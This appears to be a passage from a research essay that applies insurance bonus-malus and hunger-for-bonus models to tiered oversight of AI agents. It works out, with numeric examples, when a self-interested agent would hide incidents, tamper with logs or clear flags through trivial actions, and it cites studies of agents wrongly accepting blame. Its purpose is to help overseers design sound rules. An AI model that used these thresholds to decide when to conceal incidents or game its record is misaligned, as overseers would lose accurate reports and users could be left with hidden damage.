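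| Level | Safer agent, λ = 0.1 | Riskier agent, λ = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 79.4% | 19.0% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 8.4% | 12.4% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 21.2% | 11 |
| 5 (closest) | 1.2% | 27.0% | 23 |

The safer agent spends more time at level 3 than at level 2, because a flag at level 1 takes it straight to level 3. The ratio still rises, and Ágoston and Papp prove that it does so for any fixed penalty. Their proof is by induction from the cheapest class upward. After rescaling, each class's share is a sum of positive multiples of the shares of the classes just below it, and they show that if the ordering holds for those classes, it holds for the next one.

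The theorem has four conditions. A period without a claim moves the driver exactly one class. A claim moves the driver back a fixed number of classes, except near the top of the scale, where there may not be enough classes left. A second claim in the same period has no further effect. The driver has the same chance of a claim in every class.

Ágoston and Papp give an example with four classes in which the ordering fails because a second claim does count. The riskier of two drivers has more claims on average but fewer years with two claims. From the cheapest class to the most expensive, the ratios are 0.82, 1.35, 1.29 and 1.82, so being in the third class is slightly weaker evidence of risk than being in the second. The premiums that best match each class's risk are 315.9, 326, 325 and 331.7. An overseer with agents like these would do best to review level 3 a little less than level 2. The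 reversal is tiny, though, and requires an odd pattern of claims.

Hiding is a bigger threat to the ordering, because the theorem ranks agents by how often they get flagged, not by how often they have incidents. The theorem still holds if an agent hides the same fraction of its incidents at every level. The riskier agent, which has five times as many incidents as an honest safer one, is still relatively more common at stricter levels as long as it hides less than 80% of its incidents. At 80% the two agents have the same distribution across levels, and beyond that the order reverses. If the riskier agent hides 90%, it spends 0.25% of its time on close review, against 1% for the safer agent.

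So the ordering holds even if riskier agents hide somewhat more, provided that agents with more incidents still get more flags. Drivers probably meet this condition. In the simulations from *Optimal Claiming Strategies in Bonus Malus Systems and Implied Markov Chains*, the loss below which a driver does better not to claim rises only slowly with the accident rate. Under an old Spanish system, a driver who considers only cost hides between 3% and 9% of accidents, depending on class, which raises the share of time in the cheapest class from 73.5% to 74.5%. But the average accident in that model costs about ten times the highest annual premium. An AI agent that hides an incident bears no such cost, so these percentages don't show how much it would hide.

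Risk can also fail to rise with each level of review if hiding depends on the level. Suppose the riskier agent hides 90% of its incidents on light review but can't hide any on medium or close review. Its long-run shares on light, medium and close review are 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, against 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for the honest safer agent. The ratios of the riskier agent's shares to the safer agent's are 0.99, 0.75 and 4.6. An agent on medium review is therefore more likely to be the safer kind than an agent on light review, and an overseer who assumed that risk rises with each level would be wrong about the step from light to medium.

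### Agents that leave before the levels settle

Stationary shares describe an agent that has been at work for a long time. In the three-level example, the gap between the agent's current chances and the long-run shares is multiplied each week by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is at most one half. This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which also determines how quickly other chains converge. If the riskier agent starts on light review, its chances of being at the three levels five weeks later are 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19, already close to the long-run shares.

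Rules with slow promotion take much longer to reach the long-run distribution. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, has four tiers of autonomy. It recommends at least 3 work cycles in the first tier before promotion, then 5 in the second and 8 in the third, with no critical errors in the evaluation period. A critical error brings immediate demotion. The tier alone doesn't determine an agent's chance of promotion in the next cycle, because an agent with seven clean cycles in the third tier is closer to promotion than one that has just arrived. The rule is still a Markov chain if the state includes both the tier and the number of clean cycles. Lemaire and Zi expanded the state in the same way for a Belgian rule that gave special treatment to drivers with four claim-free years in a row.

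Suppose an agent drops one tier after each critical error and nothing else delays promotion. In the long run, an agent with a 9.5% chance of a critical error per cycle (λ = 0.1) spends 30% of its time in the most autonomous tier, compared with 90% on light review under the three-level rule. An agent with λ = 0.5 spends 76% of its time in the lowest tier and almost none in the highest. Slow promotion therefore spreads agents across the tiers in a way that insurers could achieve only with a nine-class penalty.

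Even an agent that makes no errors needs 16 cycles to reach the top tier, and it may be retired before the long-run shares become a good guide to how it spends its time. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models due for withdrawal, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, a life of about 70 weeks. If a cycle lasts two weeks, an agent built on that model would have 35 cycles. Without a single error, it would spend 16 of them, or 46%, below the top tier, although its stationary share there is zero. In April 2026, OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would shut down five of its Codex coding models.

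Car insurance has the same problem over decades. *Modeling and Performance of Bonus-Malus Systems* (2014) describes a German system with 29 classes in which a new customer needs at least 25 years to reach the cheapest class. The study replaces the stationary distribution with an age-corrected one, which averages over the years that customers stay. With average stays of about 7 and 13 years, many good drivers in the German and Italian systems are still near the class where they started. The average premium also follows risk less closely than the stationary distribution suggests, because the insurer has less time to learn how risky each customer is.

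A short working life has a large effect even under the three-level rule. If each agent starts on close review, as a cautious overseer would want, and works for only four weeks, the safer agent averages 7.9 hours of review a week and the riskier one 11.9. The riskier agent therefore gets 1.5 times as much review, compared with 3.9 times in the long run. Both agents get most of their review in the first two weeks.

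An overseer could carry the record over when a new model replaces the old one. Insurers usually do something similar when a driver changes company, by passing on the driver's class or claims history. But the old model's flags may predict little about the new one. If the overseer instead starts a new record, and new agents begin on light or medium review, whoever runs a heavily flagged agent can clear its record by replacing it. The age-corrected model leaves this out, since it assumes that how long customers stay is unrelated to their risk or their claims. That assumption is questionable, according to the study, because drivers in expensive classes are more likely to leave.

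## When hiding an incident pays

We have assumed so far that an agent hides a fixed share of its incidents. How many a self-interested agent would hide depends on how much worse off a report would leave it. Actuaries have studied the same question since the 1950s in their work on "hunger for bonus", drivers' tendency to leave small accidents unclaimed to keep a no-claims discount.

The Swedish actuary Carl Philipson coined the phrase, according to his obituary, *In Memoriam Carl Philipson*. In *The Swedish Systems of Bonus* (1960), he used it to describe what happened after Swedish insurers toughened their rules in 1952. He pointed out that every bonus system in effect contains a minimum claim, and that each driver is free to choose the amount. *Optimal claim behaviour for third-party liability insurances* (Dellaert, Frenk and colleagues, 1990) traces the mathematics to Grenander, who in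 1957 published equations for the best minimum but did not prove that a single cut-off was the best rule. The 1990 paper proves that it is, for a driver who decides whether to claim soon after each accident. This is because a claim raises the premium by the same amount whatever the damage, while the cost of not claiming grows with the repair bill.

### The reporting threshold

Suppose an insurer covers all damage and has two classes, with premiums of 100 and 160 a year. A driver in either class pays 160 next year if they claim this year and 100 if they don't. The driver has a discount factor of 0.95, so a payment of 1 next year matters as much as 0.95 today.

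A claim raises next year's premium by 60. It has no effect after that, because the premium in the following year depends only on next year's claims. In today's money the claim costs

0.95 × (160 − 100) = 57.

Claiming raises the driver's discounted future cost by 57, so the driver does better to pay for any smaller loss without claiming. This amount is the driver's reporting threshold. A driver with damage of 40 should therefore pay the 40, while one with damage of 80 comes out 23 ahead by claiming. In general, the threshold is the discounted future cost after a report minus the discounted future cost after staying silent.

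The threshold is the same in both classes, since a driver in the expensive class has already paid this year's 160 and can't get it back. Fields Institute's *Should you be honest in reporting losses to your insurer?* gives the same result for drivers who dislike risk. The chance of an accident doesn't matter here either. But a driver who has already claimed once this year has no reason to hide a second accident, because another claim costs nothing.

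Holtan (2001), in *Optimal Loss Financing under Bonus-Malus Contracts*, describes the threshold as part of a driver's "true deductible". The contract may promise to pay for everything, but the driver bears the first 57 of any loss, either directly or through the higher premium. Most surcharges last longer than a year, and Holtan derives a simple formula for one that fades gradually. If the surcharge starts at *m* a year and shrinks to a fraction *k* of its size with each year that passes, and the interest rate is *r*, the threshold is

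*m* / (*r* − ln *k*).

With a $300 surcharge, *k* = 0.87 and 5% interest, this comes to about $1,585, more than five times the first year's surcharge. How quickly a penalty fades therefore strongly affects how much a driver hides.

### Thresholds with several classes

Holtan's formula assumes that the driver knows all future premiums. In a system with several classes, the driver may have another accident before the effect of the first claim has worn off, and may hide that one too. The cost of a claim today then depends on what the driver will do later. *Optimal Claiming Strategies in Bonus Malus Systems and Implied Markov Chains* solves this problem by repeated approximation:

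1. Guess the driver's total discounted cost from each class onward, assuming no more accidents.
2. Set the threshold in each class to the gap between two of these costs: the one for the class a claim leads to and the one for the class a clean year leads to.
3. Recalculate the cost from each class, now including the chance of an accident and the damage the driver would pay for under these thresholds.
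4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure always converges because discounting makes the first guess matter less with each round. After *n* rounds, it gives the right answer for a driver who plans *n* years ahead and relies on that guess for everything later.

Take the three-class system described earlier, with premiums of 100, 130 and 160. Suppose the driver has a 10% chance of an accident each year, the damage follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 200, and the discount factor is again 0.95. The first guess puts the total costs at 2,000, 2,030 and 2,088.5, which gives thresholds of 28.5, 84 and 56. After a few rounds they settle at 33, 90 and 57:

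| Premium | Threshold | Accidents hidden | Time in class, all accidents claimed | Time in class, with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 15% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| 130 | 90 | 36% | 9.9% | 8.3% |
| 160 | 57 | 25% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The threshold is highest in the middle class because a claim there makes next year's premium 160 instead of 100, a difference of 60. At either end of the scale, the difference is only 30. The first guess was too low mainly because it ignored that a driver who moves up to the middle class has more at stake in the next accident.

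Hiding also changes the transition matrix. The threshold depends only on the driver's current class, so the moves between classes still form a Markov chain. In each row, the chance of a claim falls to the chance of an accident above the threshold, and the chance of a year without a claim rises by the same amount. For the middle class, the chance of moving up falls from 10% to 6.4%. This driver hides only about 17% of all accidents, but the time spent in the most expensive class falls by nearly half, because reaching it takes claims in two consecutive years and hiding makes both less likely. The same effect should appear in oversight of AI agents if the strictest level requires several flags close together, so having few agents at that level may be falsely reassuring.

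Under the old Spanish system, the study's example, any claim moves the driver to the most expensive class, so drivers in the cheapest class lose the most by making a claim. With premiums from 70 to 100 and interest of 5%, the reported thresholds are about 84 in the cheapest class and 27 in the most expensive. Both are small compared with the cost of an average accident, which is why the driver in this example hides fewer than one accident in ten.

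The same kind of calculation gave a very different result for Belgium. In *La soif du bonus* (1977), Lemaire applied an earlier version of the algorithm to the Belgian rules and 225,330 real accidents from 1970. A driver who followed the best strategy would hide 41% of accidents and, in the long run, spend 72% of the time in the cheapest class instead of 46%. The standard premium was 10,000 francs, and about 40% of the accidents cost less than 3,000. So the amount of hiding depends as much on how many small incidents there are as on the rule. This is worrying for the oversight of AI agents if most of their incidents are as small as the deleted configuration file.

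Lemaire's highest threshold, about 26,000 francs, is for a driver in one of the worst classes who has gone two years without a claim. Two more claim-free years would take this driver straight to a much cheaper class under the Belgian four-year rule, so it is worth paying for quite serious damage out of pocket rather than making a claim.

### What the insurer sees

In all these models the insurer knows only what drivers report. Two models from 2026 keep this assumption and change other parts of the problem.

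Enzi and Thonhauser add a fixed contract length and a way to return to the low premium. A driver who reports a loss moves to the high premium, then returns to the low one after a fixed period without another report. They contrast this with earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which a driver moves to the better class as soon as a loss goes unreported. The insurer could apply that rule only if it knew about every loss, including the hidden ones.

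In the numerical example, the contract lasts 5 years (if the unit of time is a year), the clean period is 2 years and the average loss is 1. A driver on the low premium hides less as the contract nears its end, because less time is left to pay the higher premium. A driver on the high premium who has gone 1.6 years without a report hides any loss below 0.15, because the low premium is only 0.4 years away. Later in the contract, this driver reports more, once too little time is left to benefit from the low premium. The pattern makes sense, but the exact thresholds are rough, because Enzi and Thonhauser computed them on a coarse grid and each change in the threshold is exactly one grid step.

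*Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second insurer. It assumes that both insurers see only reported losses, on the grounds that monitoring drivers is impossible or too expensive. Drivers can switch insurers each year and tend to prefer the cheaper one, but service and loyalty also matter. Drivers keep their class when they switch.

With two classes, the threshold exactly equals the discount factor times the percentage surcharge for a claim times the average of the two insurers' basic premiums, weighted by the driver's chance of choosing each. If both insurers charge 100 and add 60% after a claim, the threshold is 0.95 × 0.6 × 100, or 57 again. It is the same whichever insurer the driver has now. Competition therefore leaves a reason to hide, but weakens it where drivers are sensitive to price, because insurers then charge less and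 a surcharge proportional to the premium shrinks too.

In Liang and colleagues' main example, the surcharge is 25% and the basic premiums are about 36 and 33, which implies that drivers hide losses below a threshold between 8 and 9. The average loss is 141, so they hide only about 4% of their losses. This result depends on a driver's record following them to the other insurer. If drivers could start afresh there, a claim would cost them much less and they would have little reason to hide one, but neither insurer would learn much about its customers. The same goes for AI agents that move between overseers.

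The models above also use fixed rules. An insurer might instead estimate each driver's risk from the claims so far and set the premium accordingly. *Ex Post Moral Hazard and Bayesian Learning in Insurance* (Ludkovski and Young, 2010) studies such an insurer over two periods. Depending on the type of driver, the best strategy may be to report everything, nothing or a random selection of losses. A single threshold is therefore a feature of fixed rules, and it may not hold when the overseer estimates risk from the record.

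### The hide-or-report condition for AI agents

For an AI agent, the choice involves five quantities. *R* is the future oversight cost of a report, such as four weeks of waiting for approvals. *B* is the benefit of reporting, for example help with the repair. *K* is the cost of hiding, which includes the effort of covering up and any reluctance to deceive that the agent has acquired in training. The chance of discovery is *q*, and *D* is the cost to the agent if the overseer discovers the incident. Reporting costs *R* − *B* and hiding costs *K* + *qD* on average, so a self-interested agent hides the incident if

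*K* + *qD* < *R* − *B*.

The driver is a special case in which the insurer never finds out and hiding takes no effort, so *K* and *q* are zero. The benefit of reporting is the insurer's payment for the damage, so the driver hides any loss smaller than *R*, which is 57 in the two-class example.

Suppose that for some agent *K* = 1, *q* = 0.3, *D* = 20, *R* = 10 and *B* = 2. Hiding costs 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 and reporting costs 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent hides. If *D* rises to 25, hiding costs 8.5 and the agent reports. If *R* falls to 8 instead, reporting costs 6 and the agent also reports. The decision is close, and a modest change in any of the five would reverse it:

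| Quantity | Value in the example | The agent reports if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *K*, cost of hiding | 1 | above 2 |
| *q*, chance of discovery | 0.3 | above 0.35 |
| *D*, cost if discovered | 20 | above 23.3 |
| *R*, oversight cost of a report | 10 | below 9 |
| *B*, benefit of reporting | 2 | above 3 |

*D* and *R* are usually linked, because an incident the overseer discovers also leads to a flag. In the example, *D* could be the normal cost of a flag, 10, plus 10 more for hiding the incident. The company with the four-week rule has no extra penalty for hiding, so its *D* is no higher than its *R*. With the other numbers unchanged, it would have to discover at least 70% of hidden incidents to make reporting worthwhile. An overseer could also treat self-reported incidents more lightly than detected ones, which lowers *R* without changing *D*.

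The condition gives a reporting threshold only if some term in it changes with the size of the incident. For drivers, *B* grows with the damage. For agents, the chance of discovery may grow instead, since people notice a missing folder sooner than a missing file. Suppose the chance of discovery is 1% for each deleted file, up to 100 files, and the other numbers are as before. The agent then hides deletions of fewer than 35 files and reports larger ones. Now suppose the overseer also makes the review longer for worse incidents, so that each deleted file adds 0.2 to *R*. What the agent expects to lose by hiding and what it loses by reporting then rise at the same rate, and the agent hides deletions of every size. In this example, matching the length of the review to the harm suppresses reports of large deletions, which the overseer needs most.

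An agent that has already hidden one incident also has less reason to report a new one, because the close review that follows a report may uncover the old one. Suppose the chance of this is 20% and *D* is 25, which was enough to make an agent with no hidden incidents report. The expected loss from reporting is now 10 + 0.2 × 25 − 2 = 13. If the agent hides the new incident and the overseer discovers it, the same review follows, so the expected loss from hiding is 1 + 0.3 × (25 + 5) = 10, and the agent hides again. Heavier penalties for concealment can therefore keep an agent honest if it has been honest so far, yet do little to make an agent that has already hidden an incident start reporting again.

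### Foresight

An agent gains from hiding an incident only if it gives enough weight to what happens later. *K* and *B* mostly arise immediately, whereas the extra oversight and the chance of discovery come afterwards. If the agent in the example multiplies all later effects by a weight *w*, it hides when 1 + 6*w* < 10*w* − 2, that is, when *w* is above 0.75, so it would report if it gave the future half the weight of the present.

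Many AI agents start each task with no memory of the last one, so the four weeks of close review would fall on later runs of the same model. An agent that cares only about the current task has no reason to avoid the review. An agent about to be retired is in a similar position. In the model of Dellaert and colleagues, a driver in the last year of insurance claims for every loss, however small.

An agent could also come to hide incidents without foreseeing any benefit from doing so. If a developer keeps the versions of an agent with the cleanest records and discards the others, versions that happen not to report incidents will be kept more often.

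### Dislike of oversight

A driver dislikes a higher premium because it costs money, but it is less clear why an AI agent would mind a person reading its commands. The most likely reason is delay, since an agent whose training rewarded finished tasks may treat a wait for approval as an obstacle. In that case, *R* is above zero even if the agent has no feelings about being watched. If approvals are quick, or the developer doesn't count waiting time against the agent, *R* may be close to zero.

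Some evidence suggests that agents do not avoid blame very consistently. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when someone wrongly accuses them of a mistake. In one task, a compliance officer tells the agent that a scan has flagged a report the agent had posted, and mentions the legal department. According to the records, the security team had approved the post and it contained no secrets. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read those records, took the post down anyway and partly accepted that it had leaked something. Across the tests, it undid correct work and accepted blame in 35% of its runs. In 8% of its runs, MiniMax-M2.7 undid correct work without accepting any blame.

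An agent trying hard to avoid flags would have pointed to the approval. The results therefore count against the assumption that agents try to avoid flags, at least when a person is confronting them. They are weaker evidence about the deleted configuration file, because an accused agent may simply be going along with its accuser, and an agent that stays silent about deleting a file hasn't been accused. The results also raise a separate problem for an overseer who relies on self-reports, since some confessions will be false.

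### Knowledge of the rule

The agent also needs some idea of how much a report will count against it. The company in the example put its policy in the agent's instructions, but an overseer can keep a penalty score on a server without telling the agent. Even drivers usually don't know their own accident rate, which they would need to calculate their thresholds, according to the study of the Spanish system. The study also notes that a driver may report for ethical reasons whatever the calculation shows.

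Keeping the rule secret leads to more reports only if the agent underestimates *R*. Uncertainty alone makes no difference, because the condition depends on the average *R* that the agent expects. An agent that thinks *R* is equally likely to be 4 or 16 hides incidents in the same cases as one that knows it is 10. Secrecy also weakens the incentive to take care, because an agent that doesn't expect a flag to have consequences has no reason to avoid one. A widely used rule is also hard to keep secret. Anthropic publishes the limits that Claude Code applies, so a later model could learn them from its training data.

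### The ability to hide

An overseer can often record every command an agent runs, whereas an insurer can't follow every driver. A deletion then appears in the log whether or not the agent mentions it. To hide it, the agent would have to tamper with the log, which is harder than saying nothing and so raises *K*. But the log only helps if a person or a monitor examines it and recognises the incident, so *q* may still be low.

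*Deviant Machines* (2026) gives two examples of how much a search can miss. Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the first automated scan after an attack found only a quarter of the secrets that a more thorough method later recovered. The agent in the example would report if its chance of discovery were 75%, as in the first case, and hide if it were 25%, as in the second. Neither figure is a proper estimate of *q*, because both leave out anything still undiscovered and both come from searches by people who already knew that something had gone wrong. The chance of discovery is probably lower for a routine incident that nobody suspects.

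Even if the agent can't hide anything, the company that runs it may be able to. *Deviant Machines* points out that the operator of an agent controls the record, the labels in it and the timing of any disclosure. If a company expects closer attention from a regulator after a report, the same condition applies to it, with its own *R* and *D*. California requires the developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. *Deviant Machines* finds that nearly every incident it discusses appears to fall outside the definition, although it leaves individual cases to a separate legal analysis. The law sets no penalty for not reporting incidents outside the definition, so a company needs other reasons to report them, such as the risk that a customer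 or an employee will make them public.

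## How the speed and shape of decay change the incentive to hide

The hide-or-report condition takes *R*, the oversight burden of a report, as given, but *R* depends on how the penalty score fades. The published rules for AI agents don't come with a calculation of *R*, so the derivations below start from simple assumptions about how oversight burdens the agent.

### One flag under exponential decay

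Suppose the score decays exponentially and oversight is proportional to the score. A flag of weight *w* still adds *w*e^(−*t*/τ) to the score after *t* days, where τ is the memory time, about 1.44 times the half-life. Each point of score costs the agent *k* per day in delays, and the agent discounts the future at a rate *r* per day. Adding up the discounted cost of the flag over all later days gives

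*R* = *kw*τ / (1 + *r*τ).

This formula is Holtan's formula for a fading insurance surcharge in different notation. At ACGP's decay rate of 5% a day, τ is about 19.5 days. For an agent that doesn't discount the future, the total loss is then 9.75*k* from a high-severity flag of 0.5 and 1.95*k* from a low-severity flag of 0.1.

The agent's current score doesn't appear in the formula. An agent with 50 old flags keeps them whether or not it reports a new incident, so they cancel out of the comparison. The next flag therefore penalizes this agent as much as it would penalize an agent with a clean record.

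*R* is also the amount the agent saves by avoiding a flag, whatever method it uses. Faster decay shortens the memory and so weakens the motives for care, avoidance and concealment together. Suppose taking care is worthwhile for the agent only when *R* is above 3, and hiding an incident only when *R* is above 6. A memory time that puts *R* between 3 and 6 then produces care without concealment. If the two thresholds are swapped, no memory time can do this, because hiding becomes worthwhile at a lower *R* than care does.

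Take the agent from the earlier example, for which hiding costs 1, the chance of discovery is 0.3 and help with the repair is worth 2. If the overseer discovers a hidden incident, the agent loses the normal cost of a flag plus 10. Let *kw* be 0.5 and leave out discounting:

| Memory time in days | Loss from reporting | Expected loss from hiding | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.75 | Report |
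| 10 | 3 | 5.5 | Report |
| 15 | 5.5 | 6.25 | Report |
| 20 | 8 | 7 | Hide |
| 40 | 18 | 10 | Hide |

The agent switches from reporting to hiding at a memory time of about 17 days, which is a half-life of 12 days. Preventing the incident saves the agent the smaller of the two losses, from reporting or from hiding, so that loss measures its motive for care. Each extra day of memory raises this motive by 0.5 before the switch but only 0.15 after it, because the agent is then penalized only if the overseer finds the incident. An overseer who extends the memory past the switch loses the reports and gets little extra care.

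All this assumes that a longer memory means more oversight in total. An overseer with a fixed number of review hours can't offer that, and has to make each day's review lighter if it lasts longer. Let *M* = *kw*τ be the total oversight that a flag brings, before discounting. Then

*R* = *M* / (1 + *r*τ).

If the total delay is fixed at 20 hours, the speed of decay makes no difference to an agent that doesn't discount. If the agent discounts by 5% a day, those 20 hours count as 16 with a memory time of 5 days, 10 with 20 days and 6.7 with 40 days, so faster decay makes all three motives stronger. Advice to lengthen or shorten an agent's record is therefore of little use unless the overseer has said whether the hours of review will change too.

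### Thresholds

Many rules tighten oversight only when the score passes a cutoff, which concentrates the motive on agents close to it. Take a cutoff of 0.5 for ACGP's trust debt as an illustration. A 0.1 flag raises an agent's debt from 0.35 to 0.45 and changes nothing. If the debt is already 0.45, the same flag takes it to 0.55, and it needs

ln(0.55 / 0.5) / 0.0513 = 1.9 days

to fall back to the cutoff. (The 0.0513 is −ln 0.95, the daily decay rate.) The same calculation gives the extra time under strict oversight for other debts:

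| Debt before a 0.1 flag | Extra days of strict oversight |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 3.6 |
| 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 2.00 | 1.0 |

The motive to hide a minor incident peaks at the cutoff and then declines slowly. The motive for care follows the same pattern, so an agent well below the cutoff has little selfish reason to hide an incident or to prevent one. Under this rule, even a high-severity flag brings no strict oversight for an agent with no debt, because it raises the debt to the 0.5 cutoff but not past it. At a debt of 0.45, the same flag brings 12.5 days of strict oversight.

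The zero in the table is slightly too low for an agent that plans ahead. If another 0.1 flag arrives the day after the flag at 0.35, the debt reaches 0.53 and the agent gets one day of strict oversight, which it would have avoided without the earlier flag. An agent that expects more flags has some motive to hide incidents at every level of debt. An overseer who wants to spread this motive evenly can increase oversight in proportion to debt, for example by reviewing 10% of actions at a debt of 0.5 and 20% at a debt of 1.

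### Clean-period resets

Suppose a flagged agent stays under close review until it has gone 30 days without another flag. If it reports an incident during that time, the 30 days start again, so a report on day 2 adds two days to the review and a report on day 29 adds 29. An agent under close review therefore has the strongest incentive to hide an incident just before the review is due to end. The incentive remains once the agent returns to light review, since a report then would put it back under close review for a full 30 days.

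The day-29 figure is too low for an agent that expects more incidents, because a later flag may interrupt the new waiting period too. If flags arrive at random at a rate λ per day, a report on day *s* delays relief by an average of

(e^(λ*s*) − 1) / λ

days. For an agent with one flag every 30 days on average, this is 2.1 days for a report on day 2 and 49 days for one on day 29. (The net increase in close review is smaller, because an agent released earlier might soon have been flagged again.) The report on day 29 is now about 24 times as costly as the one on day 2, up from 14.5 times.

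A reset also gives an agent very little reason to be careful right after a flag. An agent flagged in the morning loses only a few hours of progress if it has another incident that afternoon. It has equally little reason to hide that incident, so an overseer should get its most honest reports from agents that have just been flagged.

A 30-day rolling window creates the same incentives as a 30-day review that restarts with each flag, if a single flag in the window is enough to trigger close review. Under both rules, the review ends 30 days after the latest flag. If oversight is instead proportional to the number of flags in the window, each flag adds its own share of oversight for 30 days, whether the agent reports the incident on day 2 or day 29 of an existing review. The stronger temptation to hide incidents late in a review therefore comes from all-or-nothing review, and a rolling window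 alone doesn't remove it.

Rewards that grow with a clean record also give the agent more to lose. In the numerical example of Enzi and Thonhauser, the high premium is 1.1 a year, while the low premium starts at 1 and falls by 0.14 for each year without a report. A driver with four clean years pays 0.44 and would immediately go up to 1.1 after reporting a loss. The approaching end of the contract reduces what the driver stands to lose, but an AI agent may not have a known end date. If an overseer keeps relaxing review as the clean record gets longer, the agents with the best records have the strongest reason to hide their next incident.

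### Windows in actions and in days

An agent can easily clear a window of 50 actions by taking trivial ones. Suppose it loses 0.01, in the units of the earlier example, for each trivial action. It then loses at most 0.5 from a flag, far below the loss of about 8.6 at which the agent in that example starts hiding incidents. The agent would report every incident but have almost no reason to prevent them, so honest reports alone don't show that a rule is working.

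The AWS score offers some protection against this. A sudden run of pointless file reads could lower an agent's marks for efficiency and for consistency, which measures drift in its use of tools. If both fell to zero, the total couldn't exceed 65, which is too low for the trusted tier. But 65 would still be enough to promote an agent from probation, and an agent on probation has to earn promotion by reading and listing anyway.

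Waiting out a flag under calendar decay may do little harm if the work isn't urgent. In the threshold example, an agent with a debt of 0.55 would have to delay its risky tasks by only 1.9 days.

Calendar decay also gives busy agents a stronger motive to hide. If strict oversight delays every action equally, the same flag causes 100 times as much total delay for an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day as for one that takes 20. With a window of 50 actions, both agents have 50 actions delayed. An overseer can prevent agents from clearing a flag by waiting or by taking trivial actions if it requires both a minimum number of days and a minimum amount of substantial work. But this slows recovery, which raises *R* again.

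### How long records should last

Economists have studied how long to keep a record when the aim is to motivate the person it describes. In the model of Hörner and Lambert, a worker's ability changes over time, and a market pays the worker the output it expects. A rater observes past output and decides what to tell the market. To forecast ability as well as possible, the rater would discount old output at a rate κ, which is higher when ability varies a lot relative to the noise in output. If the rater must use a single exponential rate and wants the most effort, the best choice is

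κ√*r*,

where *r* is the worker's discount rate, measured relative to the speed at which ability returns to its average. A patient worker, with *r* below 1, should have a rating that forgets more slowly than forecasting requires, because the prospect of better ratings far in the future still motivates them. An impatient worker needs a rating that reacts and forgets quickly.

Hörner and Lambert prove that the best exponential rating gets more effort than any moving window. The best rating of all adds two exponentials together, one fading at the forecaster's rate κ and the other at the worker's discount rate *r*. To see how much this matters, take κ = 4 and *r* = 0.25, and let the cost of effort be half its square, so that the efficient level is 1. Their formulas then give:

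| Rating | Effort |
|---|---|
| Best moving window | 0.67 |
| Full disclosure of past output | 0.71 |
| Best single exponential | 0.74 |
| Best sum of two exponentials | 0.79 |

This argument applies only in part to windows such as the one AWS uses. In the model, a rating motivates the worker only because the market learns something from it, and a window is a poor guide to ability. But if an overseer has committed to a formula, a flag can penalize the agent even when the score is uninformative. Suppose a 20-day window and an exponential score with a 20-day memory time impose the same total oversight per flag, and the agent discounts by 5% a day. The discounted penalty is then 63% of the undiscounted penalty under the window and 50% under the exponential score. The exponential score is better where users read the scores and choose between agents, though the window may be better for a fixed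 rule whose only purpose is incentive.

*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) reaches a different conclusion about how long records should last, because it focuses on keeping information flowing. Sellers in its model switch between good and bad quality, and buyers leave feedback after each purchase. If the average seller isn't worth buying from and records last forever, the market eventually collapses, because every good seller turns bad at some point and gets a negative record. Buyers then gradually raise their estimate of that seller, but never above the average, so they don't buy from the seller again or find out whether quality has recovered.

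The remedy is to delete negative records after a fairly long time and positive ones soon or immediately. Deleting a negative record gives the seller another chance, and keeping it for a while first limits how many bad sellers have blank records. Long-lasting positive records take good sellers out of the blank-record group, until nobody wants to buy from the rest.

For example, suppose a good product is worth 2 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. At any time 40% of sellers are good, each seller has one chance a month to sell, and a seller's quality is redrawn every ten months on average. Under Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas, the best policy is to delete negative records after about 6.9 months and positive ones within 1.6 months.

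The collapse happens only if a bad record stops the seller from trading. The danger is real for an overseer who suspends flagged agents, but much smaller for one who keeps them working under closer review, because their work continues to produce evidence. Probation under the AWS rule falls between these two cases, because a demoted agent's work shows how well it reads files but not whether it has become safer at deleting them.

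*Limited Records and Reputation* (2009) studies fixed windows, in which each new partner sees only a player's last *K* actions. It finds that players behave very differently under limited records than under complete ones. Hörner and Lambert point out that a short memory lets a player rebuild a reputation, but this can tempt the player to alternate between good and bad conduct.

### Records that the agent can edit

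None of these recommendations on length considers an agent that can keep its own incidents out of the record. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo assume that feedback is always honest. Their results don't change much if buyers leave feedback only some of the time, but this covers only the case where good and bad reports are equally likely to go missing. In one extension, sellers can work to improve their quality, but they can't suppress a bad review. The advice to keep negative records for a long time is therefore unsafe for self-reported incidents, where each extra month on the record also makes hiding more attractive.

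Hörner and Lambert come closer in an extension with two kinds of effort. Productive effort raises output but reveals nothing about ability. Unproductive effort adds no output, but it improves a signal that the market uses to judge ability. The best rating still counts that signal, because otherwise productive effort would not affect the worker's reputation. With κ = 4, *r* = 0.25 and equal unit noise in the two signals, the worker puts in 0.24 units of unproductive effort for every unit of productive effort. So an overseer may have to accept some gaming to motivate productive effort. But unproductive effort in this model is only wasted, while a hidden incident can leave a user with lasting damage.

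A more patient agent still gives more weight to future penalties. But this stronger motive doesn't necessarily lead to more effort, because an agent with control over its record can avoid penalties by hiding incidents instead.

Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, models that kind of control directly. A firm chooses high or low quality for each customer and can then erase the result from its record, which costs less than supplying high quality. Some firms are honest: they always supply high quality and never erase anything. The rest do whatever pays. Customers see the results that remain but not how many are missing, and they don't know how old the firm is. (*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) makes a similar assumption for players who meet at random and can each erase signals from their own records.)

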